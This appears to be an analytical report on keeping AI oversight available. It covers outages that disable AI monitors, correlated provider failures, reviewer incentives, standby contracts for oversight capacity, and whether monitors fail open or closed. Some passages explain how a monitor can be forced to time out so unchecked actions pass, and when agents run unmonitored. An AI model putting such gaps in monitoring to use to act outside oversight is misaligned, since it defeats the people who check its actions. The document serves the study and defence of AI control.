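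The experiment sent artificial requests to small models on a single chip, with harsher retry settings than the OpenAI library's defaults. It shows that retries can keep a lightly loaded service down, but not how often this happens to commercial services.

### The authorisation overload of 20 April 2026

Retries also prolonged the ChatGPT outage of 20 April 2026, when a brief fault exposed a shortage of spare capacity for authorising requests. According to OpenAI (2026), the system's caching and routing also made the overload worse.

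Caching and routing normally reduce strain, but they can add to it during a fault. A cache keeps recent answers so that the software doesn't have to send the backend the same request again. If many of these answers expire during a fault, the backend gets a burst of requests when it can least handle them. Routing can move traffic away from a strained group of servers and overload the next group. Some users also had to log in again, which sent more requests to a system already short of capacity. OpenAI's planned fixes include making sure that backend faults don't trigger unnecessary logins.

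*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes a common way to classify such failures, by whether the initial shock and the effect that sustains the failure each add work or remove capacity. The April outage apparently began with a loss of capacity and continued because of extra work. Repairing the original fault would not have been enough, and much of OpenAI's response reduced the load. Engineers reversed changes that were increasing traffic, moved requests gradually to healthier servers and made the caches keep answers for longer. They also added backend capacity or switched to replacements where needed. Authorisation recovered by about 8:20 a.m. Pacific time, an hour after the trouble began, and ChatGPT as a whole by 9:00.

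Caching permissions for five minutes instead of one can cut the number of permission checks by up to 80%, but it also weakens a safeguard, because a person or agent may keep revoked access for up to four minutes longer.

Moving the traffic gradually was also important. On 14 July, a routing change sent far more of ChatGPT's web traffic than intended to a small part of its capacity, disrupting the service for about 40 minutes. OpenAI (2026) found that its existing safeguards had not prevented the shift. In March, a circuit breaker, which pauses automated operations when something looks wrong, had itself contributed to an outage. It had stopped part of the system that assigns computing power to models. According to OpenAI, other software kept queuing changes during the pause, based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and took several model servers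 out of service together.

### How often AI services fail

Published figures on reliability vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected the providers' own figures for the 90 days to 4 September 2026. OpenAI reported that its APIs, which let other companies' software use its models, were available 99.94% of the time. Anthropic reported 99.5% for the Claude API. A monitor would normally use an API of this kind. Over a year, those rates would mean about 5 hours of downtime at OpenAI and 44 at Anthropic. Both rates are averages across all models and types of customer.

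Incident records give a much worse picture. In *AIDA*, a registry of AI outages, Wu (2026) counted 709 disruptions lasting between an hour and a day at 17 model developers between January 2025 and 12 October 2026. They add up to 2,586.5 hours, or about 1% of the period for the average developer. But OpenAI's disruptions came to 887 hours and Anthropic's to 838, more than 5% of the period for each. The two companies' own figures cover only the latest 90 days. Wu's totals probably also include the full length of incidents that affected only one model or a fraction of requests. Wu's figure might matter to a customer whose monitor runs on the affected model, while another customer might not notice the incident.

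User complaints grow with the number of users, so they are a poor way to compare services. On 3 September 2026, complaints about ChatGPT peaked at over 35,000 and complaints about Grok at about 1,200, even though Grok was down for longer. Ookla's count of 51 days of heavy disruption in early 2026 compares each service with its own median, which adjusts for size but perhaps not fully for growth. This may matter for Claude, which accounted for 39 of those days and whose use was growing quickly. ICTbusiness reports that ChatGPT's median daily complaints fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, when OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly users. With that many users, a falling count suggests a real improvement.

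### Why a second provider may not help

Suppose a company uses provider A for its monitor and provider B as a backup, and each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. The chance that both are down is

$$P(\text{A and B down}) = P(\text{A down}) \times P(\text{B down, given that A is down}).$$

If the failures are independent, the last term is also 1%, and both providers are down at the same time for 53 minutes a year. If 30% of A's downtime coincides with B's, that rises to 26 hours. Even a 10% overlap means almost nine hours. The providers' availability figures are the same in all three cases, so a buyer can't work out the overlap from them and would need to compare when past incidents happened.

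AI providers can fail at the same time because they rely on the same cloud or network companies. Faults at Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, nine days apart in October 2025, both affected AI platforms. On 28 August 2026, Anthropic blamed a problem with Claude Code on the web on an unnamed "upstream cloud provider". Notebookcheck points out that customers can rarely tell which services share infrastructure. Markets that depend on the same market makers have a similar weakness.

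One provider's failure can overload another if customers switch, even if the two providers have nothing in common. If A and B are the same size and each runs at 70% of capacity, B's load rises to 140% of its capacity when all of A's customers arrive. With $N$ equal providers at utilisation $u$, the failure of one raises the utilisation of the rest to $Nu/(N-1)$.

| Equal providers | Load on each survivor if all run at 70% and one fails | Highest normal load that leaves room for one failure |
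|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140% | 50% |
| 3 | 105% | 67% |
| 4 | 93% | 75% |
| 5 | 88% | 80% |

This assumes that all the demand moves and spreads evenly. In practice, many customers have no backup and wait. If two equal providers each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, the other reaches its limit only when 43% of the failed provider's load moves to it. But AI providers differ greatly in size. If the failed provider is five times as large, the other reaches its limit when less than 9% of that load moves.

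A customer can also exceed its own request limit at the backup provider. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several AI providers, includes a simulation in which 100 requests switch at the same moment to a provider that allows 15 a minute. Even with perfect scheduling, the provider would need almost seven minutes to accept them all. If each request retried every second, the provider would receive up to 6,000 attempts a minute. *FailureAtlas* recommends lengthening the wait before each retry by a partly random amount, so that the retries don't all arrive together.

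The surviving provider may also limit newcomers to protect its regular customers. Such limits are closer to a market maker's withdrawal than to plain overload. ICTbusiness reports that Ookla included "demand-management policies" among the points at which AI services now fail. A company that sends its backup 1% of its requests on normal days can't assume that its quota will cover the other 99%.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

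ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. The times in the table, converted to UTC, and the explanations come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and eWeek.

| Service | Trouble began | Recovery | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
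| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Routing fix at 15:17, incident closed at 16:55 | A routing error |

eWeek's figure of 93 minutes for the overlap matches the time between OpenAI's first errors and Anthropic's recovery. It may be too high, because OpenAI fixed its routing error after 34 minutes, and Xinhua describes the errors that followed as a separate period. The three services were certainly in trouble together for about half an hour, and perhaps for the full 93 minutes.

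Claude and Grok are the pair most likely to have shared a cause. Their problems began within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to users. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic among the companies using SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis. Anthropic also rents another SpaceX data centre, Colossus 1, for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). But Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not said whether its problems were connected to SpaceXAI's. Claude also recovered 51 minutes before Grok, which could mean that the causes were different or that Anthropic moved its work elsewhere.

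Extra users from Claude and Grok were probably not the main cause of ChatGPT's trouble, because a routing change solved it while the other two were still down. The timing is roughly consistent with people switching, since ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour after theirs, and the extra users might have contributed to the second period of errors. Some news coverage blamed a fault in one of Microsoft's cloud regions for all three outages, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's incident history.

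Coincidence is also possible. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, observed that morning that outages are common, though it is unusual for all three services to go down together. By a rough estimate from Wu's totals, at the average rates since January 2025, an outage as long as Grok's would overlap with an incident at Anthropic about 12% of the time and with one at OpenAI about 9% of the time. If those overlaps were independent, it would overlap with both about 1% of the time, though the true chance is probably higher if incidents cluster in busy hours. Such an overlap is rare, but with so many outages it could happen without a common cause.

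Google's Gemini, the other large service, stayed up as far as is known. Users reported problems, but Google acknowledged no incident. A company with Gemini as its backup could probably have switched, while one that had paired Claude with Grok would have lost both for most of the morning.

### Monitors that depend on these services

All these reports concern general AI services, and none measures a monitor. The claim that a monitor can't return a verdict when the service it runs on can't answer is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) provides a little direct evidence from 3 September, quoting a notice from Cursor, which makes a programming tool, that its "review agents" had degraded along with its Grok models.

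Using a different model from the same provider gives limited protection against outages. A smaller, cheaper model is a natural choice for monitoring a larger one, as Claude Haiku 4.5 might monitor Claude Opus 5. But both were returning errors on the same morning in July, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5* (2026). In March, a network fault hit two other Claude models together, and Anthropic fixed it by moving the work to healthy infrastructure (*Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6*, 2026). On 25 July, a faulty settings update at OpenAI disrupted logins and other functions across ChatGPT, the API and Codex. OpenAI reversed the update, but an automated system reapplied it and caused a second outage. These cases fit the finding of *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents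 in Microsoft's language-model services.

Tools that watch for outages have the same weakness. Downdetector, the website behind Ookla's complaint counts, depends partly on the network company Cloudflare. When Cloudflare had a major incident in November 2025, Downdetector was also degraded for about 22 hours, according to IsDown's *Downdetector.com, API and Explorer* (2025).

Running a monitor on a different provider from the agent isn't always safer. If both use provider A and A goes down completely, the agent can't propose anything new, so there is little left to check. An agent is more dangerous when it keeps running without its monitor. If the agent is on A and the monitor is on B, and each is down 1% of the time independently of the other, the agent runs unmonitored for about 87 hours a year. If 30% of their downtime coincides, that falls to about 61 hours. So although overlapping failures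 are harmful between a monitor and its backup, they can be helpful between a monitor and the agent it watches.

This argument works only if the agent can't act without the failed service. Wu studied automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain and found that on the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of addresses releasing new trading programs fell by about a third. The programs already in use kept trading as usual because they didn't have to use an AI model. If an AI monitor had been watching them, an outage could have disabled the monitor without stopping the trading.

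Where the agent does depend on A, a company could run the main monitor on B and keep a backup monitor on A. If A failed completely, the agent would stop, and if B did, the backup would still work. Claude Code's fallback, which usually hands monitoring to the model that is doing the work, has the same advantage. However, a model checking its own actions may repeat its own mistakes, so the backup would be available more often but might judge less reliably. Partial failures are also common. Before the main outage on 3 September, Claude Sonnet 5 had a separate 19-minute incident, during which a backup monitor on that model could have failed while an agent on another Claude model kept working.

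## Paying oversight providers to stay available

In October 2026, hackers broke into so many organisations that the firms victims call for help began turning them away. Companies with standby contracts had paid in advance to avoid being refused, but such a contract is worth little if the provider has promised the same few responders to other clients who are likely to call that week.

### The shortage of October 2026

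Guy Segal, chief executive of Sygnia, told Reuters that the company's teams were already overworked on 29 October when a client in Asia reported a breach. An American firm facing a ransom demand, a cryptocurrency company and several European companies also called that day, and Sygnia turned them all away. Segal said the American firm then tried to pay the ransom, but the hackers replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity.

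Most of the 16 firms in the Reuters survey reported large increases in breaches, but they counted different things.

| Firm | Reported for October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | A year earlier |
| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | Its 2026 average |
| Kroll | 72% more incidents | A year earlier |
| LevelBlue | 60% more incidents | A year earlier |
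| Rapid7 | 41% more incidents, but no more severe ones | A year earlier |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% more incidents | A year earlier |
| Sophos | No more incidents, but 23% more billable hours | A year earlier |
| Huntress | No more incidents | A year earlier |

The Sophos figures show that a team can run short of capacity even when the number of incidents doesn't rise. If a team at 85% utilisation needs 23% more hours for the same number of cases, its utilisation rises to 105%. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, reports a much larger change at Palo Alto Networks, where investigations that one consultant could once handle now need teams of five to 20.

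It is less clear what caused the shortage. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, was wary of the idea that hackers using AI were overwhelming defenders, because the growth Rapid7 saw was in minor intrusions. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) also cautions that the reports don't show that AI caused the extra work.

Response firms usually handle a surge by borrowing people. Palo Alto Networks moved staff from other projects, but its subcontractors were already fully booked because of the same attacks. Hiring is slow, and the insurance broker Marsh said in November that incidents were increasing faster than firms could recruit and train responders.

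Clients with standby contracts probably fared better than other victims, but the evidence is limited. Marsh, as quoted by EconoTimes, said that these clients may receive priority, while organisations without a contract may get help on a best-efforts basis. Reuters did not compare how long the two groups waited. Priority seems to have had limits, because Reuters reported that GuidePoint Security received five times as many calls for its response teams from regular customers, and a firm can't give all its regular customers priority at once.

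### Promising the same teams to many clients

The industry calls a standby contract a retainer. In a 2025 assessment of response firms, IDC, a market research company, found that many firms sold retainers in several tiers and that clients could spend them on a very wide range of services. Kroll offers credits for strengthening a client's defences before an incident, according to its *cyber insurance services* page. LevelBlue promises some clients a response as soon as one hour after an incident is confirmed, according to Enterprise Security Tech. A client can get all of these benefits without knowing how many responders the firm is holding in reserve, or how many other clients those responders are reserved for.

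Suppose a firm has ten response teams and 40 standby clients. In an ordinary week, each client has a 5% chance of needing a team, independently of the others. On average two clients call, and the chance that more than ten do is about three in a million, so the firm would run out of teams about once in 6,600 years.

Then someone publishes a flaw in software that all 40 clients use, and each client's chance of needing help that week rises to 50%. About 20 call, and the firm has to refuse half because it has only ten teams. Ten teams would be enough in only about one such week in 900.

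The firm could easily have missed this in its own records. If a week like that comes once in ten years, clients make about 1,058 calls over the decade and the firm refuses about ten of them. It could truthfully advertise that it answers 99% of emergency calls.

Sharing teams among clients can be honest, and it makes standby affordable, just as an insurer can cover many houses without enough money to rebuild them all at once. The firm oversells when it prices and describes its promise as though clients' emergencies were independent. To keep the chance of running out of teams below 5% even in the bad week, it could accept only 14 clients. If ten teams cost $8 million a year, each client's share would rise from $200,000 to about $571,000.

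Many companies rely on an insurer's panel, a list of response firms that policyholders can call. This is a weaker arrangement than a retainer. Kroll says it is on more than 50 panels. According to Marsh, a firm's place on a panel doesn't guarantee that it has reserved any capacity. Policyholders may assume that it does until they are attacked.

### How far oversight resembles market making

Market makers and oversight providers both have scarce capacity, and both are usually private businesses that can leave. The two fail in a crisis for different reasons and deal with too many customers in different ways.

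| | Market maker | Oversight provider |
|---|---|---|
| What runs out | Capital and room for more risk | Trained people, computing power, attention |
| Cost of staying | Losses of its own money | Overload, fatigue, liability for a bad decision |
| Response to excess demand | A worse price | Delay, refusal or a careless check |
| Who else can step in | Anyone with money who finds the price attractive | People who know the system and have permission to act |

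A market maker worried about a falling share can lower the price it pays for it. Some sellers will then wait, and the low price may attract an investor who had no plans to trade that day. Salaried reviewers can't adjust a price in this way. They receive the same pay for the two-hundredth proposal as for the second, and the agents sending them proposals pay nothing. So reviewers let cases wait or check them less carefully.

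A higher fee can still attract outside responders, particularly if another client's problem is less urgent. It helps the two administrators with four hundred proposals much less, because an outside responder can't approve anything without access rights and wouldn't know which restart would cut off customers.

A market maker who buys a $100 share can't lose more than $100 on it, but a review firm might charge $5 to check an action that could destroy a client's records. If a court can hold the firm responsible for the loss, one mistake could cost it more than years of fees. The firm can protect itself by refusing doubtful actions or by withdrawing during an attack. A contract that caps its liability for honest mistakes would make the firm more willing to stay, but would also give it less reason to be careful.

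Several lessons from markets still apply despite these differences. A contract should measure a provider's availability during emergencies, not its average availability, and should require a minimum quality of review as well as a response. The provider has to have capacity in place before a crisis, and exemptions for extreme conditions can excuse it just when its customers need it.

The encouraging evidence from the New York exchange is harder to apply to AI oversight. A small obligation there apparently made other traders more willing to quote prices, but it is hard to see how one firm's promise to review AI actions would make other firms review more. Unlike market makers, who trade with one another all day, two review firms with different clients may never share a case.

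### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

Paying reviewers to be present doesn't ensure that they check anything, and the problem gets worse as AI becomes more reliable. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's account of their argument, a reviewer of very reliable AI spends nearly all day confirming correct work, so the pay needed to keep the reviewer vigilant rises sharply.

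Suppose a proper check costs a reviewer a dollar's worth of effort and always finds an error if there is one. The employer can't observe the effort, so it pays a bonus $R$ whenever the outcome turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong with probability $p$, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by $p$. The reviewer will check only if

$$pR \ge 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R \ge \frac{1}{p}.$$

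The bonus has to be $20 if the AI makes an error in one case out of 20, and $1,000 if it makes an error in one case out of 1,000. At the lower error rate, the employer pays the bonus on almost every case because almost every outcome is correct.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no bonus scheme based on accuracy can cap the expected cost as errors become rarer. If payment is proportional to the number of correct results, the cost grows at least in proportion to $1/p$. Other accuracy-based rules might slow the growth to the logarithm of $1/p$. Auditing a random sample of ordinary cases doesn't help, because the reviewer's work will almost always look correct there too.

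Yin and colleagues propose planting errors for reviewers to catch. If the employer plants an error in 2% of cases and pays the reviewer $50 for each one caught, checking a case earns the reviewer an extra dollar on average, however reliable the AI is. If the reviewer catches them all, the scheme costs the employer about a dollar a case. The scheme depends on the reviewer being unable to tell planted errors from real ones.

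Planted cases also take up reviewers' time. If five reviewers each take five minutes a case, adding one planted case an hour to a surge of 57 cases an hour raises the average wait from 17.6 minutes to 27.5. Planting errors in 0.5% of cases and paying $200 for each catch would give the same incentive with a quarter of the extra work. Stopping planted cases during a surge would remove the incentive when reviewers are most tempted to hurry.

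The model doesn't allow the employer to fine anyone, although a fine of $1,000 for each missed error would also motivate the reviewer in the example, and would cost nothing if the reviewer missed none. But if errors are one in a million, the fine would have to be $1 million, which a firm might be able to pay but a reviewer could not. The model also assumes that reviewers know how often the AI fails. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies workers who misjudge what AI can do, and describes related work in which supervisors may never learn whether the machine is better than they are.

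The paradox applies more to calm periods than to attacks. Dangerous actions may be common during an attack, so a reviewer who knows about the attack has more reason to check each case. By then the main constraint is time, which a bonus can't increase.

Bastani and Cachon suggest that an employer might rationally delay adopting better AI, accept its occasional failures without review, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. A more practical idea in the Wharton account is to use AI whose weaknesses are predictable, so that people know where to look. For a standby contract, this means sending outside reviewers the kinds of action most likely to go wrong rather than a random share of the queue.

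### Writing the contract

The main objection to strict market-maker duties is that firms will refuse to sign, and a contract that pays for crisis capacity has to address it. Stricter terms cost more, and the extra cost can be estimated.

The contract should specify an amount of work as well as a response time. A firm can meet a one-hour response target by sending one person to a job that needs 20. Checking the 400 proposals at five minutes each takes a little over 33 reviewer-hours, so finishing in two hours requires 17 reviewers, 15 more than the company has awake. The extra reviewers also need access rights beforehand. For a backup monitor, the contract should reserve enough requests per minute to handle all the company's traffic.

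The contract should also specify how long the reserve will last. Some defenders Sabin quotes expect the present wave of attacks to continue for 12 to 18 months. Fifteen people can help for a night, but round-the-clock cover for a month needs several times as many. Providers will be more willing to sign if the contract limits both the number of people and their hours.

Keeping those people idle would be expensive, so a provider can give them interruptible work, such as reviewing old logs or testing defences. Retainers that clients can use for other services help pay for staff in quiet periods, but only clients whose work can wait should share the reserve.

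The duty should begin at a trigger both sides can observe, such as an average wait above ten minutes for a quarter of an hour, provided both can read the queue. A trigger such as "a confirmed incident" could lead to an argument over who confirms it, and one that depends on the provider's judgement lets the provider delay. A customer could abuse an automatic trigger by sending routine work to the reserve, so the customer should pay for each hour used. This also addresses the provider's reasonable fear of being used as cheap extra staff.

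Providers need a regular fee for keeping people available and a further payment when they respond. A regular fee alone leaves them better off if nobody calls, while payment only for emergencies gives them no income to build a reserve.

Let $F$ be the annual readiness fee and $r$ the annual cost of being ready. Let $\pi$ be the chance of one call in a year, $w$ the payment for responding and $k$ the cost of doing so. Finally, let $\phi$ be the chance that the provider fails despite trying, and $D$ the penalty for failing. If a failed response earns nothing and costs nothing except the penalty, the provider breaks even when

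$$F=r+\pi\bigl[(1-\phi)(k-w)+\phi D\bigr].$$

The penalty therefore adds $\pi\phi D$ to the fee. With a 20% chance of a call and a 10% chance of failing when called, a $1 million penalty adds $20,000 a year. If the provider expects to fail half the time because most calls will come during a common shock, the penalty adds $100,000. A small firm that could not survive the penalty would charge more or refuse to sign, so the objection that penalties deter providers is strongest for large penalties and small firms.

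Exemptions from the provider's duty should be narrow. Unusually high demand should not qualify, since that is what the customer has paid to be protected against. Reasonable exemptions include danger to staff, a legal order to stop, and a customer's failure to give the access it promised. A widespread cloud outage is a harder case. Excusing a provider that could have bought a second connection removes its reason to buy one, but no provider can protect itself against every network failing. In such cases, the contract could require the provider to refund the readiness fee without imposing the full penalty, which would keep some incentive to prepare without deterring every small firm.

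If a firm still has people available, the penalty for breaking its promise must exceed what it could gain by sending them elsewhere. Losing a $100,000 retainer won't deter a firm if another victim offers $500,000 more for the same team. If all the firm's people are busy, the penalty can't make anyone available, but it can discourage overselling beforehand by making it expensive for the firm to sell more promises than it can keep.

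**A limit on promises sold.** The provider should disclose how much capacity it has promised to all its clients under a stated common shock, and how much it actually has. In the example of the ten teams, a promise to 14 clients would probably hold, but a promise to 40 would fail. Clients need an independent check of these figures because the provider has an interest in overstating its reserve. This term is the most likely to put providers off, since it can nearly triple the price. It would be more acceptable if it applied to every provider, because a firm that limits its sales alone will lose customers to competitors whose cheaper promises look identical until a crisis.

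If there are still too few responders, such as ten teams for 20 callers, somebody has to decide who waits. Serving clients in order of their fees rewards those who paid for the reserve, but might put a retailer before a hospital. Serving the greatest harm first seems fairer during an emergency, but clients who expect to be rescued anyway have less reason to pay beforehand. One compromise is to sell access to eight of the ten teams and use public money to keep the other two for urgent public needs. Priority rules don't add teams, however, so if all 20 callers buy first priority, ten of them still get no help.

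### Winter Storm Elliott and the limits of penalties

Electricity markets have penalized failures to deliver emergency capacity on a far larger scale than any AI contract has. PJM runs the power grid for all or part of 13 American states and Washington, DC. It pays power plants to commit to being available, through auctions it normally holds years in advance. In January 2014, extreme cold put about 22% of its generating capacity out of action. PJM responded with much heavier penalties for plants that failed to deliver in an emergency, and gave the money to those that delivered more than they owed. It allowed few excuses, and plants had to pay even if they couldn't get gas.

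Winter Storm Elliott struck on 23 December 2022. By the next morning, nearly 47,000 megawatts of PJM's capacity, about a quarter of its total, had failed unexpectedly. Most of it was at gas plants, and in most cases the owners gave PJM less than an hour's notice. PJM avoided blackouts partly by asking customers to use less power, while some of its neighbours had to cut off power to customers.

The penalties were large compared with the payments. In much of the region, a megawatt of promised capacity earned about $50 a day, or $18,250 a year. PJM charged roughly $3,000 for each megawatt-hour a plant owed but didn't deliver, and the emergency lasted about 23 hours in total. A plant that produced nothing could owe around three times its annual payment.

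PJM charged about $1.8 billion in penalties. Generators complained that it had underestimated demand, declared the emergency when it shouldn't have, and penalised plants it had not called early enough. Lincoln Power, which owned two gas plants in Illinois, filed for bankruptcy, citing the charges. In December 2023, federal regulators approved a settlement that reduced the total to about $1.2 billion. They had also allowed PJM to narrow the conditions that trigger the penalties.

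The failure rate was slightly higher in 2022 than in 2014, which is inconclusive evidence against penalties. The temperature fell very quickly in 2022, and more plants might have failed if their owners had faced no penalty. Owners had also gone through years with hardly any penalties, so they may have thought protection against cold was a poor investment. Even so, penalties of several times the annual fee didn't make the capacity reliable.

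The settlement shows a risk in using a similar contract for AI oversight. A provider that expects to negotiate its penalty down by a third will treat a $3 million penalty as a $2 million one. The settlement also reduced the bonuses of the plants that had performed, since those bonuses came from the charges. A smaller penalty that the customer can collect promptly, perhaps from a deposit, may motivate a provider more than a large one that leads to a year of litigation.

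A power plant's performance is also easier to measure than a reviewer's. PJM can measure a plant's output in megawatts every five minutes, and one delivered megawatt is as good as another. A review firm facing a similar penalty could avoid it by approving every case on time. Its contract would need to provide for planted errors or later checks to measure the quality of its reviews, and some of those results might arrive long after the crisis.

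### A public provider of last resort

Even good contracts can't cover every common shock, because keeping enough idle capacity for the worst week in a century would be enormously expensive. Financial markets deal with this partly by relying on a central bank.

In a panic, investors usually buy US government bonds, known as Treasuries. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, foreign investors, bond funds and hedge funds all sold them to raise cash. The dealers in this market, mostly large banks, bought heavily until they ran up against their own risk limits and bank capital rules. Even Treasuries became hard to sell without accepting a poor price.

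The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began buying Treasuries instead. At the peak it bought about $75 billion a day, and by the end of June its holdings had grown by more than $1.5 trillion. It also offered dealers more loans and temporarily relaxed a capital rule that discouraged banks from holding Treasuries. The market recovered. A stricter duty to quote could not have achieved this, because the dealers' main problem was a lack of capacity to hold more bonds.

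Nobody could fill quite the same role for AI oversight. The Federal Reserve can create the dollars it needs, and a Treasury is the same bond whoever sells it, but a government can't produce 500 reviewers overnight who understand a particular company's systems. It would also struggle to see where reviewers were needed, because no public price moves when a company's review capacity runs short.

Government cybersecurity agencies are the most obvious candidates for incident response, and the European Union has begun to build something closer to a common reserve. Its Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025 provides for private response firms, contracted in advance, to help with serious incidents affecting governments and critical services. Unused hours can go to preparation. The EU assigned the reserve €36 million over three years. At an assumed €250 an hour, €12 million a year pays for 48,000 hours, or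 about 30 full-time responders. That could help one country's hospitals a great deal, but it would do little in a month like October 2026. The reserve also hires from the same private industry, so in a shock that hits many organisations at once, it partly redirects existing responders instead of adding more.

AI developers that train new models on thousands of chips could do more for automated monitors by pausing some of that training and using the chips for safety checks. This is the nearest equivalent to the Federal Reserve's ability to expand in a crisis, because the capacity already exists and its usual work can wait. The extra chips would help with a surge in requests to monitoring models, but they would not have helped much in the ChatGPT outage of April 2026, when the shortage was in the system that authorises requests. A developer also can't provide this support when its own network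 fails.

Public money can also limit the damage after oversight has failed. A cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025 stopped production at its main British plants for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre put the cost to Britain at about £1.9 billion, spread over 5,000 organisations. According to Stewarts' *Cyber The Policyholder Review* (2026), the British government provided a £1.5 billion loan guarantee to help stabilise the company and its suppliers. The guarantee protected suppliers who had no control over the carmaker's security, but it could not restart a factory or investigate a break-in, so responders would still be needed.

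Companies that expect a rescue can end up preparing less for a crisis. After 2020, hedge funds went back to buying Treasuries with large amounts of borrowed money, and by late 2023 one of the trades that had unravelled in March 2020 seemed to be larger than before. The funds may have returned partly because they expected the Federal Reserve to step in again, but the government had also issued far more debt, which made the trade more profitable. Jaguar Land Rover's experience suggests a weaker effect. It was losing about £50 million a week, and a guaranteed loan still has to be repaid, so few companies would choose its position.

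A rescuer can discourage free riding by charging more than private standby would have cost. If standby costs $200,000 a year and a crisis comes once in ten years, a company that waits for a rescue saves $2 million between crises, so the rescuer would have to charge at least that much. A bank might pay that, but a hospital in the middle of an attack probably couldn't, and no government would leave it without help. The threat of a high charge therefore isn't credible where the danger to the public is greatest.

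For organisations like that, collecting the money beforehand makes more sense. A government could require each to hold a minimum standby capacity and contribute to a shared reserve, with higher contributions from those running more AI agents in dangerous roles. Small organisations would find this expensive, and some might use fewer agents, which is a real loss if the agents are useful. But without the requirement, an organisation that can't afford enough oversight for an emergency is relying on responders whom somebody else has paid to keep ready.

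## Slowing or stopping AI systems when checks run short

An organisation that can't find more reviewers in a crisis can cut the number of actions that need them. It can stop its agents from doing anything irreversible while checks are slow, and let them continue with work that is easy to undo. This doesn't depend on an outside provider keeping a promise, but somebody has to bear the consequences of whatever the agents leave undone.

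### Two products that fail in opposite directions

Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service through which companies use OpenAI's models, screens users' requests and the models' replies for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, as it stood in April 2026, the service fails open, meaning that a request still completes without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The reply carries the usual success code and an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered".

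Microsoft advises customers to check for that object. Customers who do can withhold the reply, which turns a fail-open filter into a fail-closed one. Those who check only the success code won't know that anything went wrong, and those who display text as the model produces it may find out after the user has read some of it.

Anthropic says that where its server reviews Claude Code's actions, Claude Code blocks any action that doesn't receive a verdict, for example because the check timed out. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, the agent stops work until the user sends another message. Reading files and making most edits in the project folder don't need a verdict, so a short outage interrupts only the riskier work.

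The same program fails open in one case. When an agent starts helper agents, the monitor normally reviews each helper's work before the main agent reads its report. If the monitor is unavailable, the report arrives anyway, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This exception is reasonable because the main agent can still check the report after it arrives, unlike an action such as deleting a database, which a later check can't undo.

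The choice between failing open and failing closed depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the share of unchecked items that the check would rightly have stopped, $H$ the average harm from letting one of them through, and $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Failing closed is cheaper when

$$pH > (1-p)B.$$

Suppose one chatbot reply in 1,000 is harmful, the average harm is $200, and withholding a good reply costs $1 in lost time. Failing open then costs 20 cents a reply on average, compared with about $1 for failing closed. Now suppose one agent action in 1,000 would destroy data worth $100,000, and a delay costs $10. Failing open then costs $100 an action on average, compared with about $10 for failing closed. Microsoft and Anthropic may therefore both have made the right choice for their own products.

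A crisis can change these figures, however. If somebody learns how to make the chatbot's filter time out, harmful requests will concentrate when it isn't working. Once one reply in 100 is harmful, failing open costs $2 a reply and the chatbot should fail closed too. But failing closed lets anyone who can overload the monitor stop the agents.

### When nobody answers in time

For actions that need a person's approval, Besanson requires the designer to state a reversibility window, the time in which the action can still be undone without growing costs. If no reviewer can deal with the case within that window, the system must deny the action. If this happens too often, the designer can add reviewers, block that kind of action outright, or escalate earlier. Escalating earlier gives reviewers more time to respond but also sends them more cases.

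In Besanson's algorithm, if a manager refuses a purchase, the agent makes a new plan, but if nobody answers in time, the agent's whole run ends. Ending the run relieves an overloaded queue, since a stopped agent sends no more cases. It can also leave a job half done, with the parts ordered and nobody booked to install them.

The alternative to stopping is to treat silence as permission. nocode.tech reports that one version of Claude Code in 2026 waited 60 seconds for an answer to a clarifying question, then told the agent to proceed without one. That may be tolerable when the question is which of two layouts the user prefers. It would be perverse for approvals, because reviewers are most often silent when they are overloaded, so the system would grant more permissions as review decreased.

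Besanson's rule assumes that doing nothing is the safer mistake. That is usually true of purchase orders, which both the worked example and the simulation in *SARC* cover, but less clearly true of an agent that protects a network.

### Handing decisions back to people

After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns decisions to the user instead of continuing to deny actions. The monitor takes over again once the user approves an action. This moves decisions to the weaker check, since human testers in Anthropic's test were about eight times as likely as the monitor to let a dangerous command through.

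The handover also follows repeated blocks, which may mean that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually happen because the monitor lacks context about the user's systems, in which case the user is the right person to ask. People may also read a prompt more carefully after a series of blocks than when it is one of dozens of routine requests that day. The testers never saw prompts that followed a series of blocks, so the eightfold figure may be too high.

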